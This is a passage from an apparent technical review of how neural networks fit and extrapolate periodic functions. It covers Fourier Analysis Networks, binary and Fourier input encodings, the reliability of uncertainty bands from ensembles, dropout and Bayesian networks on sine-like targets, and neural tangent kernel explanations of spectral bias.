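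The evidence is limited as an answer to the L3 question. Dong and colleagues plotted the extrapolation results without reporting error figures and did not vary the period systematically, so it is unclear how close FAN's starting frequencies must be to the right one for training to find it. The training setup was also generous, with 10,000 points per cycle and layers 2,048 units wide. Such a layer has 512 separate frequencies, compared with 64 in Belcak and Wattenhofer's sine networks, so some may well start close to the target.

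Later work has mostly used FAN for other purposes. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025) puts FAN layers into a language model and reports faster learning of periodic tasks than a standard Transformer. *SEMamba++* (2026) uses FAN layers to restore degraded speech. Rubel and colleagues proposed a related network that also has trainable frequencies, and evaluated it on differential equations and control problems.

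Jeong and Kim (2025), in *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?*, question whether FAN is useful because of its periodicity. They trained networks to tell noisy sine waves from pure noise. After six passes through the data, replacing some of the ReLU units with sines raised accuracy from 73% to 81%, but replacing them with tanh, which does not oscillate, worked almost as well. Cosines lowered accuracy. Jeong and Kim conclude that the gain comes from the shape of the sine near zero, which keeps more units learning. By 60 passes the difference was no longer statistically significant.

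This finding applies to classification, where the network receives a whole stretch of signal and doesn't have to continue it. When the input is the position x itself, a sine in the first layer repeats along x, unlike a tanh. So the result casts doubt on periodicity as the explanation for FAN's gains on general tasks, but it has little bearing on the extrapolation plots.

A bias towards oscillation can also make extrapolation worse when the target does not oscillate. In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), a small change to a standard architecture cut the mean squared error outside the data from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine wave, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh-shaped target. On a real electricity series, the change improved results by 23% over the shortest forecast range and about 1% over the longest.

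### Binary digits and Fourier features

All of these designs change the network. Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center instead changed only how the network receives the number x. They published *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* at the end of 2025 and revised it in 2026.

They scaled the input x to run from 0 to 1 and compared three ways of giving it to the network. The first uses a single number. The second uses binary digits, 16 of them in the main tests. The first digit shows which half of the range x is in, the second shows which half of that half, and so on. The third uses Fourier features, which are sines and cosines with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more cycles over the range. The network was the same each time, with five layers of 512 units and a non-oscillating activation. It trained on about 7,000 random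 points below 0.7 and then predicted the rest of the range.

The error measure is the average absolute error divided by the target's average distance from its mean, so predicting the mean scores 1. For a sine wave with 24 cycles over the range, the network given the raw input had an error of 1.00 on the training data. It had not fitted the wave at all, so its error of 1.00 outside the data is not evidence about extrapolation. Powell and colleagues attribute the failure to spectral bias, although the training procedure's penalty on large weights may also have contributed.

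Both encodings fitted the training data well. Outside it, the results depended heavily on the number of cycles.

| Wave | 24 cycles, binary | 24 cycles, Fourier | 22.63 cycles, binary | 22.63 cycles, Fourier | 17 cycles, binary | 17 cycles, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Triangle | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Sawtooth | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
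| Square | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 1.11 |

Each figure is the median of five runs, and for some figures the runs varied widely. For example, the binary result for the triangle wave at 22.63 cycles ranged from 0.03 to 0.50.

**The half-range copy.** The near-perfect scores at 24 cycles have a simpler explanation than both networks having learned the wave. Any two inputs half the range apart differ only in their first binary digit. For example, 0.3 begins 0.0100110 in binary, and 0.8 begins 0.1100110. The Fourier features of two such inputs are also identical, except for the slowest sine and cosine.

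If a network doesn't use that one coarse feature, its prediction at 0.8 equals its output at 0.3, where it had training data. Its forecast from 0.7 to 1 is therefore a copy of its fit from 0.2 to 0.5. A wave with 24 cycles over the range completes exactly 12 in half the range, so the copy lines up with the true wave. The same happens for any even number of cycles, whether or not the network has learned anything about the period.

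When the number of cycles is not even, the copy is out of step with the true wave. If the number differs from the nearest even number by ε, the copy of a sine wave has an error of 2 sin(πε/2). At 22.63 cycles, ε is 0.63 and the error would be 1.66, much worse than predicting the mean. For small ε, the Fourier network's error follows this formula to within about 20% around 8, 16 and 32 cycles, which suggests that the network does little more than copy near even numbers.

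Powell and colleagues then compared each network's forecast with its own output half a range earlier. At 24 cycles, the forecast and the earlier output differed by only 0.004 for both encodings. This fits the copying explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a network that had learned the wave would give the same result. At 22.63 cycles, they differed by 1.6 for both encodings, so neither network was copying. Yet the Fourier network's forecast was about as bad as predicting the mean, while the binary network's error was 0.018.

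That makes 22.63 cycles the important case. The binary network continued the sine wave for almost seven cycles beyond its data, without being given the period and without the shortcut that makes even numbers easy. Powell and colleagues say they do not know what produces this and propose no mechanism.

The failure at 17 cycles is also unexplained. A copy would be exactly half a cycle out and have an error of 2, but on the sine wave both encodings had much smaller, though still large, errors. To see how common such failures are, Powell and colleagues varied the number of cycles from 4 to 32 in steps of 0.1. Both encodings gave excellent results at every even number. Between even numbers, the binary encoding was usually better, but its error reached 0.9 to 1.1 in narrow bands near 5.3, 9.2, 14.8, 17.2 and 30.7 cycles.

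Someone who knows the period can avoid these bands by rescaling the inputs so that the range holds an even number of cycles. That would be an L2 solution, and Fourier features would then work just as well. Without knowing the period, one can't tell beforehand whether the binary forecast falls in a good band or a bad one.

The method also needs training data that extends past the middle of the range. Otherwise the first digit is always 0, and the network never learns the effect of a 1 in that position. When training stopped at exactly 0.5, the binary network's output past that point repeated its output from the first half of the range, with an error of 1.65. The method cannot forecast beyond the top of the range, because the encoding has no digits for larger numbers.

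The error also depended on the amount of data. At 22.63 cycles, it was 0.62 with 1,000 points over the full range and 0.31 with 1,500. From about 2,000 points, or 90 per training cycle, it fell steadily as points were added. With noise added to 10,000 points, the forecasts kept the right period and phase but became less accurate, with errors from 0.15 at the lowest noise level to 0.63 at the highest. All the targets were artificial and exactly periodic, and Powell and colleagues propose using real, approximately periodic data next.

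## Experiments on uncertainty bands for sine-like targets

A network's fit to its training data often doesn't show how good its forecast will be, so the uncertainty band has to provide any warning. Tests on sine-like targets show that this warning is unreliable. The same kind of method can produce a band that widens in one test and stays narrow in another, depending on the loss, the activation function and how much the networks differ from one another. Most of these tests check whether the band widens, not whether it contains the true values.

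### A wave that speeds up within the data

The curve that Jiménez and colleagues used is

sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³))

for x between 0 and 1. It goes through about 7.6 cycles between 0 and 0.4, and only about a sixth of a cycle between 0.4 and 1. The noise changes in the opposite direction. Its standard deviation is x², so there is almost none at the fast end, while at x = 1 it is as large as the wave's amplitude. A good method should therefore give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

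The deep ensemble had ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, a mean and a noise variance. On the left, the ensemble missed the curve but showed little epistemic uncertainty, and its noise estimate was much too high.

The inflated noise estimate is a consequence of the loss. When a network learns a variance along with its mean, the variance it arrives at is on average

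(true curve − prediction)² + true noise variance,

so any error in the mean counts as noise. Suppose the prediction is flat at zero where the wave swings between −1 and 1. The squared error averages 0.5 over a cycle, which gives an estimated noise standard deviation of about 0.7. The true value at x = 0.1 is 0.01.

In this example the total band, epistemic and aleatoric together, would extend at least 1.4 on either side of zero and contain the whole wave. Someone who looked only at total coverage would find nothing wrong. However, the error appears in the band as noise, which more data cannot reduce. A user deciding where to collect more data would therefore skip the region where it is most needed.

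Jiménez and colleagues attribute the poor fit to regularisation, but the data are also sparse where the target oscillates fastest. Their input distribution puts only about 3% of points below 0.1, where the wave completes six cycles. That is about 15 points in their largest training set, which has 500, and about three in a set of 100. Part of the error therefore comes from a lack of data rather than from how the networks were trained. This makes the low epistemic uncertainty harder to justify, because it is meant to reflect a shortage of data.

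### Repeating the experiment 200 times

One way to judge the size of an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is to repeat the whole experiment and see how much the predictions change, which is possible with artificial data. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets and trained ten randomly initialized networks on each.

The variance of these 200 predictions has two parts, the average variance among networks trained on the same data and the variance of the average prediction across datasets. A deep ensemble trains all its members on one dataset, so it can capture only the first part.

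| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Average deviation from the true curve, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 networks, for comparison | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.172 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
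| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

The ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the comparison value with 100 training points and a third with 500. Leaving out the variance due to differences between datasets does not fully explain this shortfall, because Jiménez and colleagues report that random starts account for most of the variance at almost every input. An ensemble that fully captured the variance from random starts should have reached more than half of the comparison value. The bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a different random sample of the data, which should capture some of the variation between datasets, but its variance was no higher.

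The Gaussian process had the largest average deviation of the methods in the table, and its variance was the same with 500 points as with 100. A likely reason is that common kernels assume the same smoothness everywhere, which doesn't suit a curve whose oscillations get faster.

The last three methods approximate a Bayesian neural network. The variational one fits a simple distribution to the weights, the Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around one trained set of weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many sets of weights in proportion to their plausibility. With 100 points, all three had more variance than the comparison. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's average variance of 2.131 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5, while the curve itself stays between −1 and 1. A band that wide would cover the curve but do little to narrow down where it is. Jiménez and colleagues write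 that every method fell below the comparison, but by their own figures these three were above it. Elsewhere they attribute the high Bayesian values to a failure to learn the curve.

Even the comparison value captures only part of the error. With more data, the 200 networks agreed more closely, but their average prediction still missed the curve at the end where it oscillates fastest. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

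### Beyond the data on x sin(x)

A common test of extrapolation is the curve x sin(x), whose oscillations grow with x. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained networks on 1,000 noisy points between 0 and 10 and tested them between 10 and 15. The training range covers about 1.6 cycles, as in Ziyin's experiment. In the test range, the noiseless curve falls to −11 and then climbs to 14, so a prediction that stays near zero needs a very wide uncertainty band to cover it.

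They compared four methods:

- Monte Carlo dropout
- DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units
- an ensemble of five networks
- Flipout, a technique for training networks with a distribution over their weights

They trained each with two losses. The standard one, for a predicted mean μ, a predicted variance σ² and an observed value y, is

log(σ²)/2 + (μ − y)²/(2σ²).

Dividing by σ² makes errors count for less where the noise is high. In this dataset the noise is about ten times as large at x = 10 as at x = 0, so once the network has learned the variances, an error at x = 10 has about a hundredth of the weight of the same error at x = 0. The alternative, β-NLL, multiplies the loss at each point by a power of the predicted variance. With the setting used in the experiment, the error at x = 10 has about a tenth of the weight.

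The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty outside the data was low with the standard loss and rose with β-NLL. A user of the standard loss would have had little warning that the prediction was no longer reliable. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori do not explain the difference. Its direction is surprising because the standard loss constrains the networks least near x = 10, so one might expect them to disagree more beyond that point.

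Flipout gave almost no epistemic uncertainty. The paper attributes this to the way Flipout reduces random variation during training. A more likely cause is that the experiment switched off the prior. Without a prior, the loss is lowest when the distribution over the weights shrinks to a single value. The result is therefore weak evidence about Bayesian networks that have a prior. Dropout and DropConnect gave too much epistemic uncertainty among the training data.

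The noise estimates were also unreliable outside the range of the data. The true noise grows by half between 10 and 15, but the ensemble and Flipout predicted a constant level. A single network with a variance output predicted a continued increase.

Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, used the same noisy curve to test a way to force the band to widen. A learned variance settles at an arbitrary level outside the training range because no data constrain it there. Their method creates artificial inputs by moving copies of the training inputs step by step towards regions with less data. It then trains the variance at those inputs towards a level chosen in advance. The mean is already trained by then, so the predictions do not get worse.

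The band widened outside the data as intended, but the same model without artificial inputs did not extrapolate its uncertainty correctly. In a related test, artificial inputs close to the data were enough to keep the band wide further out.

However, the user sets how far the band widens, and the network does not learn it from its errors. If the user chose the largest noise level in the training data, a standard deviation of about 3, a band of two standard deviations would extend about 6 units on either side of the prediction. Around a prediction near zero, it would miss both the dip to −11 and the peak at 14. Wider bands are also a drawback where predictions are good. On a set of real-world regression tasks, Segonne and colleagues found that the extra uncertainty hurt calibration, which they considered acceptable in exchange for safer estimates.

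### The Noisy Sine benchmark

The doctoral thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) uses a benchmark called Noisy Sine, whose target is sin(x) + 0.05x. Along the x-axis, the benchmark alternates between regions with dense data and little noise (standard deviation 0.05), regions with half as many points and more noise (0.25), and gaps without data. Because the curve and the noise are both known, researchers can tell which kind of uncertainty a method gets wrong.

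The Epistemic Uncertainty Coefficient is the score normally used for epistemic uncertainty on this benchmark. It is the correlation between a method's epistemic uncertainty and the sparsity of the data, with sparsity measured as the negative logarithm of the estimated data density. A high score means that the band is wider where data are scarcer.

Klein criticizes the score for ignoring the actual width of the band. Dividing every width by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. In a comparison of 27 activation functions in Bayesian networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Tanhshrink scored highest, at 0.97. Its plotted band is clearly too narrow in the gaps. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, scored only 0.47 but had a more realistic band.

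| Activation | Correlation with sparsity | AUROC | Squared error of the prediction, among the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.0137 |
| Sine | 0.72 | 0.998 | 0.0132 |
| Tanh | 0.21 | 0.993 | 0.0034 |
| GELU | 0.04 | 0.985 | 0.0029 |
| ReLU | 0.35 | 0.983 | 0.0044 |
| Sigmoid | 0.47 | 0.982 | 0.0018 |
| Tanhshrink | 0.97 | 0.914 | 0.0032 |

Klein therefore adds a second score, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random input from a gap has higher epistemic uncertainty than a random input from a region with data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two scores can differ sharply. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the AUROC was almost perfect, but the correlation between uncertainty and sparsity was close to zero.

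The AUROC is a better test of whether a band can flag inputs without nearby data, but it also doesn't measure whether the band contains the true curve, because it depends only on the order of the widths. In the earlier made-up example, the band widened sixfold and contained only 19% of the wave, yet it would have a perfect AUROC. The true curve is known even in the gaps, so coverage there would be easy to calculate, but Klein measures prediction error only where there are data.

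The sine and cosine activations had the highest AUROC because their uncertainty was already high a short distance from the data. So even with an oscillating activation, the networks didn't continue the oscillating target confidently and correctly. These networks were also less accurate among the data points, with about seven times the squared error of the sigmoid network.

The choice of activation affects the uncertainty band more than the fit. Most of the 27 activation functions fitted the data well, but outside the data some bands grew smoothly while others became erratic or very wide. A good choice for one task also does not carry over to another. The sigmoid's band looked realistic on Noisy Sine, but the sigmoid was overconfident on a two-dimensional classification task.

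### Dropout on the carbon dioxide record

The Mauna Loa experiment, published in 2015 and 2016, is an early example of how much the uncertainty band depends on the activation function. The dropout band grew with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units.

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 readings. Their plots make the tanh network look more uncertain than it was. They drew the ReLU and Gaussian process bands two standard deviations on either side of the prediction, but drew the tanh band at eight to make it easier to see. At the same scale, the tanh band would be a quarter as wide.

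Tanh networks that dropped 20% of their units began training with more uncertainty than those that dropped 10%, but by the end the two were almost the same. Gal and Ghahramani explain the difference between activations by treating a dropout network as an approximate Gaussian process, in which the activation determines the kernel. Unlike ReLU, tanh levels off for large inputs.

At a point far from the data, the ReLU network predicted zero, the average of the record after centring, which is a poor forecast for a quantity with a steady upward trend. With dropout used only during training, as is usual, the network made a similar prediction with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout at least added a wide uncertainty band, but the experiment does not show whether it was wide enough, because the plots include observed values only for the training period.

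Later results make it doubtful that dropout bands widen in general. Klein reports a comparison on Noisy Sine, from a master's thesis by Simonides, in which Monte Carlo dropout mostly failed to raise its epistemic uncertainty where there were no data. The exception was a single peak in the central region, with one activation function. This was the method's best configuration after tuning. The result may differ from the carbon dioxide result partly because Noisy Sine includes gaps, where earlier work had found dropout to be overconfident.

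### Tests in which ensembles do widen

In the same comparison on Noisy Sine, the uncertainty bands of deep ensembles widened reliably with several activation functions, and about ten members were enough for stable predictions. Klein describes the estimates as well calibrated, based on the plots rather than measured coverage. A variant that needs less computation shares most of one network among the members and trains only their final layers separately, with a penalty that keeps the members different from one another. It was competitive, but only with a suitable activation function and careful tuning of two settings.

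In a successful experiment, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained an ensemble of 15 networks on a noisy sine wave between −π and π, and its epistemic uncertainty was higher on both sides of that range. Their ensemble that failed on x sin(x) had only five members, but the target was also different, so the comparison does not show how much the number of members matters.

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, tested a sine wave with a trend,

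½(sin(4πx − π/2) + x),

which completes four cycles between −1 and 1. They left a gap in the training data and compared three methods. The first was a deep ensemble and the second a Gaussian process with a common smooth kernel. The third needs only one trained network. It estimates how often each pattern of internal activations occurs on the training data and treats unusual patterns as a sign of uncertainty.

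All three methods gave low uncertainty at the data, high uncertainty in the gap and even higher uncertainty further from the data. For the ensemble and the activation-based method, uncertainty also rose slightly towards the edges of the training regions. This is good evidence that ensembles can detect where data is missing for an oscillating target, including in a gap.

Postels and colleagues rescaled the uncertainties before comparing them, so their comparison shows where each one rises but not whether it rises enough to provide coverage. The activation-based score also has different units from the target, so it would have to be converted before it could serve as a band.

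These results conflict with Jiménez's less than they appear to. Jiménez's ensemble failed among its training data, where all its members made a similar error. The ensembles that widened did so where there were no data, so nothing forced their members to agree. Ziyin's 21 runs from different random starts amount to an ensemble of the same kind. An ensemble's uncertainty can therefore indicate a gap in the data but not a poor fit. These results do conflict with those from the five-member ensemble on x sin(x), which had low uncertainty outside its data until the loss changed.

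### The wave equation

Basu, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification methods for ML-based surrogate models of scientific applications*, tested two problems, the second of which is the wave equation. They conclude that Bayesian networks are overconfident while a well-constructed ensemble is appropriately conservative. The conservative ensemble comes from the first problem, which has no waves, so it is not evidence that ensembles are conservative on wave-like targets.

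That problem was the bowl-shaped surface x² + y². They trained on 2,500 points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and tested out to −2 and 2. They then divided the error by the predicted standard deviation, a ratio that should exceed 2 only about 5% of the time if the band is well calibrated. The ensemble had 30 networks of different depths and widths, and their standard deviation was close to zero in the training area. Outside it, the ensemble's standard deviation was a more reliable guide to the error than the Bayesian network's, which underestimated the error.

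The Bayesian network had layers of five units, while the networks in the ensemble had layers of 10 to 20. Some of the difference in their results may come from network size rather than method.

The second problem was the two-dimensional wave equation. The training data came from a numerical simulation up to time 1, and the tests extended to time 2. The networks were physics-informed: their loss also penalised predictions that violated the equation. Such networks are hard to train on this problem, and Basu and colleagues managed to train only ten. All ten had the same architecture and differed only in their random initialisation.

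This ensemble was overconfident, especially among the training data and up to about time 1.25. Basu and colleagues think its members were too similar and recommend ensembles with more varied architectures. Their explanation is plausible, but the two ensembles also differed in target, size and training, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. For the Bayesian network on the wave equation, they show maps of the ratio but don't assess them separately.

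The study's only wave problem is therefore evidence against the ensemble. It also shows that giving a network the governing equation isn't enough to make its uncertainty band reliable.

### Widening and coverage by method

None of these studies reports coverage outside the training range, so the last column of the table lists whatever evidence there is about it.

| Method | Target | Does the epistemic uncertainty widen? | Evidence on coverage |
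|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | Rising-frequency wave, fast end | No | Epistemic part too small for the error; inflated noise widens the total band |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members, standard loss | x sin(x), outside the data | Little | None |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members, β-NLL | x sin(x), outside the data | Yes | None |
| Deep ensemble, 15 members | Sine wave, outside the data | Yes | None |
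| Deep ensemble | Sine wave with a trend, gap and outside | Yes | None; widths rescaled |
| Deep ensemble, about 10 members | Noisy Sine, regions without data | Yes, with several activations | Looks well calibrated on plots |
| Physics-informed ensemble, 10 members | Wave equation | Not enough | Overconfident relative to the error |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ReLU | Carbon dioxide record | Yes | None |
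| Monte Carlo dropout, tanh | Carbon dioxide record | Stays bounded | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Noisy Sine, regions without data | Mostly not | Too narrow on plots |
| Bayesian network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Noisy Sine, regions without data | Yes, with most activations | Depends on the activation; some bands too narrow |
| Flipout, no prior | x sin(x), outside the data | No | None |
| Gaussian process | Sine wave with a trend; carbon dioxide record | Yes | None |
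| Learned variance with artificial inputs | x sin(x), outside the data | Yes, to a preset level | Depends on the level chosen |

One-dimensional tests are useful for disproving general claims, because a single clear case of a narrow band around a wrong prediction shows that a method does not guarantee a warning. Jiménez's ensemble is such a case. With artificial data, researchers also know the true curve and can draw new datasets as needed, which made the 200-network comparison possible. On most real problems, they would have to approximate this comparison. Jiménez and colleagues did so on one large dataset by splitting it into 100 separate parts, and they report the same problems there.

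These tests can't show how often bands fail in practice. The results change with the loss and the activation, and several of the published plots show each method at its best settings, chosen using the true answer, which a user with real data doesn't have. Success in one dimension is also weak evidence for success on larger problems, as the sigmoid's failure in just two dimensions suggests.

Measuring coverage would take little extra work for most of these targets, because their true values are known outside the training data. A study would have to measure it separately among the training points, in the gaps between them, and beyond their range, and report it with the width of the band.

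## Why gradient descent fits low frequencies first

Of the three claims, the slow fitting of high frequencies has the most complete theory. It starts from the fact that correcting a network's output at one training point also changes its output at others. In standard networks, this speeds up the correction of low-frequency errors and slows the correction of high-frequency ones.

### The neural tangent kernel

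The neural tangent kernel measures how much one correction moves the output elsewhere. For a network f with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, it is

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ).

Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes with one weight. The kernel is large when changing the same weights moves the outputs at x and x′ in the same direction, so correcting one output also moves the other. It is close to zero when the two outputs depend on different weights.

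Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved two theorems about this quantity in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. In a network of finite width, it depends on the random starting weights, but as the layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the spread of the starting weights. In the same limit, it also stays constant during training. Each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but together the changes are large enough for the network to learn.

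### The decay rate of each mode

Let eᵢ be the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ at training point i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. It takes five steps to derive how fast each part of the error shrinks.

1. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes each weight θₚ by −η Σᵢ eᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ.
2. If the step is small, the output at any x changes by −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) eᵢ.
3. At the training points, the list of errors e therefore becomes e − ηKe, where K is the table of kernel values for every pair of training points.
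4. K is symmetric, so any list of errors is a sum of perpendicular patterns vₖ, its eigenvectors, for which Kvₖ = λₖvₖ. One step multiplies the amount of pattern vₖ in the error by 1 − ηλₖ.
5. After t steps, the remaining fraction of that pattern is (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ, or approximately exp(−ηλₖt).

Each pattern of error, or mode, shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue λₖ. A higher learning rate speeds up all the modes in the same proportion, but above 2/λₘₐₓ, where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue, the fastest mode grows instead of shrinking. This limit on the learning rate also limits how fast the slowest mode can shrink.

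Two neighbouring training points show why slow patterns have large eigenvalues. Suppose the kernel is 1 between each point and itself and 0.9 between the two. If the errors at the two points are equal, correcting one also reduces the other, and the eigenvalue is 1.9. If they are equal and opposite, the corrections nearly cancel, and the eigenvalue is 0.1. The shared part of the error therefore shrinks at 19 times the rate of the difference. A slow wave contributes mostly to the shared part because it has nearly the same value at neighbouring points, while a fast wave can change sign between them.

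When the training points are equally spaced around a circle, the kernel depends only on the angle between two points, and the modes are exactly sines and cosines. Suppose that λₖ falls as 1/k² and that the error at frequency 1 takes 100 steps to shrink to 5% of its initial size. The eigenvalue at frequency 10 is a hundredth as large, so ηλₖt takes 10,000 steps to reach the same value and the error takes that long to shrink as much. After 100 steps, 97% of the error at frequency 10 remains.

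The number of steps needed to fit a frequency depends strongly on how fast the eigenvalues fall. The table lists this number under three decay laws, each scaled so that frequency 1 takes 100 steps.

| Eigenvalue proportional to | Frequency 2 | Frequency 10 | Frequency 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k² | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1/k⁴ | 1,600 | 1 million | 16 million |
| exp(−k) | 270 | 810,000 | 18 billion |

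### Kinks and smooth activations

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Basri and colleagues derived the kernel exactly. With inputs on a circle at an angle θ from each other, it is

(1 + cos θ)(π − θ)/(4π).

The factor π − θ comes from the kink in ReLU. An input can change a unit's incoming weights only if the unit is active for that input. The share of random units active for both inputs is (π − θ)/(2π), which falls linearly as θ increases from 0. The kernel therefore has a sharp corner at θ = 0, which adds a term proportional to 1/k² to its Fourier coefficients. This term is 1/(π²k²). It equals the eigenvalue for odd frequencies k ≥ 3, and the eigenvalues for even frequencies approach it as k grows.

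The corner also explains why networks without bias terms cannot learn most odd frequencies. Their kernel has a second, equal corner on the opposite side of the circle. The contributions of the two corners add for even frequencies and cancel for odd ones.

On spheres of dimension d, Basri and colleagues estimated numerically that the eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/kᵈ, where k is the frequency. In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency would then multiply the training time by about 1,000. High frequencies also need more data. For a pure sine wave, Basri and colleagues' upper bound on the error across all inputs grows as k/√n, where n is the number of training points, so a sine wave with ten times the frequency needs 100 times as many points to keep the same bound.

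The decay is steeper if training adjusts only the output weights. The kernel then sums products of ReLU functions instead of products of their slopes, and the kink appears only in its third derivative. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) finds that, on an interval, the highest frequency resolved after n iterations in this case grows only as the fourth root of n, so doubling that frequency takes 16 times as many iterations, as in the second row of the table. This steeper decay is one reason learning times in Dolean's simplified model varied so much more than a 1/k² law would give.

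Smooth activations have no kink, so their kernel is smooth at its peak. The Fourier coefficients of a smooth function on a circle fall faster than any power of k, and often exponentially. In the kernel regime, where the kernel stays fixed, tanh should therefore have a much stronger bias against high frequencies than ReLU. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, ReLU networks gave less smooth functions than tanh or GELU networks, which is consistent with this. The stronger bias was an advantage there because the paper's target functions are smooth.

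Duraisamy's tanh network seems to contradict the theory, because its eigenvalues fell only as k^−2.01. This may be because its inputs lay on an interval. When a smooth kernel on an interval is expanded in sine waves, its two ends generally don't join up, and that break alone produces a 1/k² tail. If so, the exponent reflects the ends of the interval and doesn't show that tanh and ReLU have equally strong biases.

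### Rahaman's argument from straight segments

Rahaman and colleagues explain the bias without a fixed kernel, starting from the straight segments that make up a ReLU network's graph. For a network with one input, let S be the sum of all the changes in slope between segments, ignoring their signs. For a function that repeats over an interval of length 1, the amplitude at frequency k can be at most

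2S/(2πk)².

A wave of amplitude 1 therefore needs an S of at least 2π²k², which is about 490 at frequency 5 and 49,000 at frequency 50. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit contributes a change in slope equal to the product of its two weights, so high-frequency waves need either large weights or contributions from many units. Training increases the weights only gradually. Rahaman and colleagues saw the weights of each layer grow as their network fitted higher frequencies.

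With d inputs, the amplitudes fall with frequency k as k^−(d+1) in almost all directions, but they can fall as slowly as k^−2 in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between the linear pieces. The numerator in the formula for the amplitudes is at most the number of pieces times the steepest slope. The speed of learning is also limited, because the effect of a weight on the amplitude at frequency k falls at most one power of k more slowly than the amplitude itself. In one dimension, the error at frequency k can therefore change no faster than a constant times 1/k.

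The kernel argument requires the kernel to stay nearly constant, and its modes are waves only if the data are evenly spread, but it predicts actual learning times. Rahaman's argument covers ReLU networks of any width and depth, but it assumes that the target is steeper than the untrained network, and it gives only upper limits for high frequencies. Two frequencies below such a limit can be learned in either order.

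A third argument does not require ReLU activations or a wide network. In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) consider any model whose output is differentiable in its weights, apart from isolated kinks, and that is trained on a bounded region by gradient descent with very small steps. They prove that the rate at which training changes the output's frequency-k component approaches zero as k goes to infinity. The theorem does not give the frequency at which the slowdown begins, or imply that a network learns frequency 5 before frequency 50.

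### The same functions at a different speed

Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, replaced ReLU with a triangular activation called Hat. It rises from 0 to 1, returns to 0 and stays there. A Hat unit is a combination of three ReLU units:

Hat(u) = ReLU(u) − 2 ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(u − 2).

Hong and colleagues analysed networks with n evenly spaced units in which training adjusts only the output weights. The ReLU and Hat versions can represent the same functions, but the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴ with ReLU and never exceeds 6 with Hat. ReLU units overlap heavily because each stays active to the end of the interval, whereas a Hat unit overlaps only with its neighbours. Dolean's windows use the same principle as the Hat units.

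When all the weights were trained to fit sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), tanh and ReLU networks with 8,000 units learned the slow wave first, but a Hat network of the same size did not. This held with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random part of the data. On Rahaman's ten-sine target, a deep ReLU network still had a loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 epochs, while a deep Hat network reached 10⁻²² after 800. The networks also had different starting weights and learning rates, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the activation.

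This result shows that Rahaman's argument cannot fully explain the order in which networks learn frequencies. Hat networks also compute functions made of straight segments, so their amplitudes at high frequencies obey the same limit, yet they learned all the tested frequencies at about the same rate. The order must therefore also depend on how the weights produce the segments, and the kernel includes this dependence.

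The Hat network also loses the benefit of early stopping seen in Rahaman's noise tests. When Hong and colleagues added a wave as noise to a low-frequency target, stopping early helped the ReLU network if the noise was high-frequency, but the Hat network's error changed over training in much the same way whatever the noise frequency.

Hong and colleagues saw a stronger bias as they widened a ReLU network from 500 to 8,000 units, whereas Duraisamy and *Spectral Energy Centroid* found that width had little effect. Their theory explains only part of this increase. The n⁴ ratio compares the slowest mode with the fastest, and a wider network adds finer modes at the slow end, but that doesn't explain why the gap between three fixed frequencies should grow.

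### Fourier features and sine activations

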